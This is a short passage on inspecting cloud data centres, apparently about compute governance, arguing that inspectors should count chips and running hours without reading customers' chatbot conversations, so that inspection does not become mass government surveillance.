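Inspecting facilities protects people's privacy only if inspectors limit what they look at. A large cloud data centre holds the work of many thousands of customers, and one that hosts a popular chatbot handles the conversations of millions. An inspector who only counts chips and the hours they run learns very little about these people. If the law also let the inspector read their requests, a government could watch millions of people without entering their homes.
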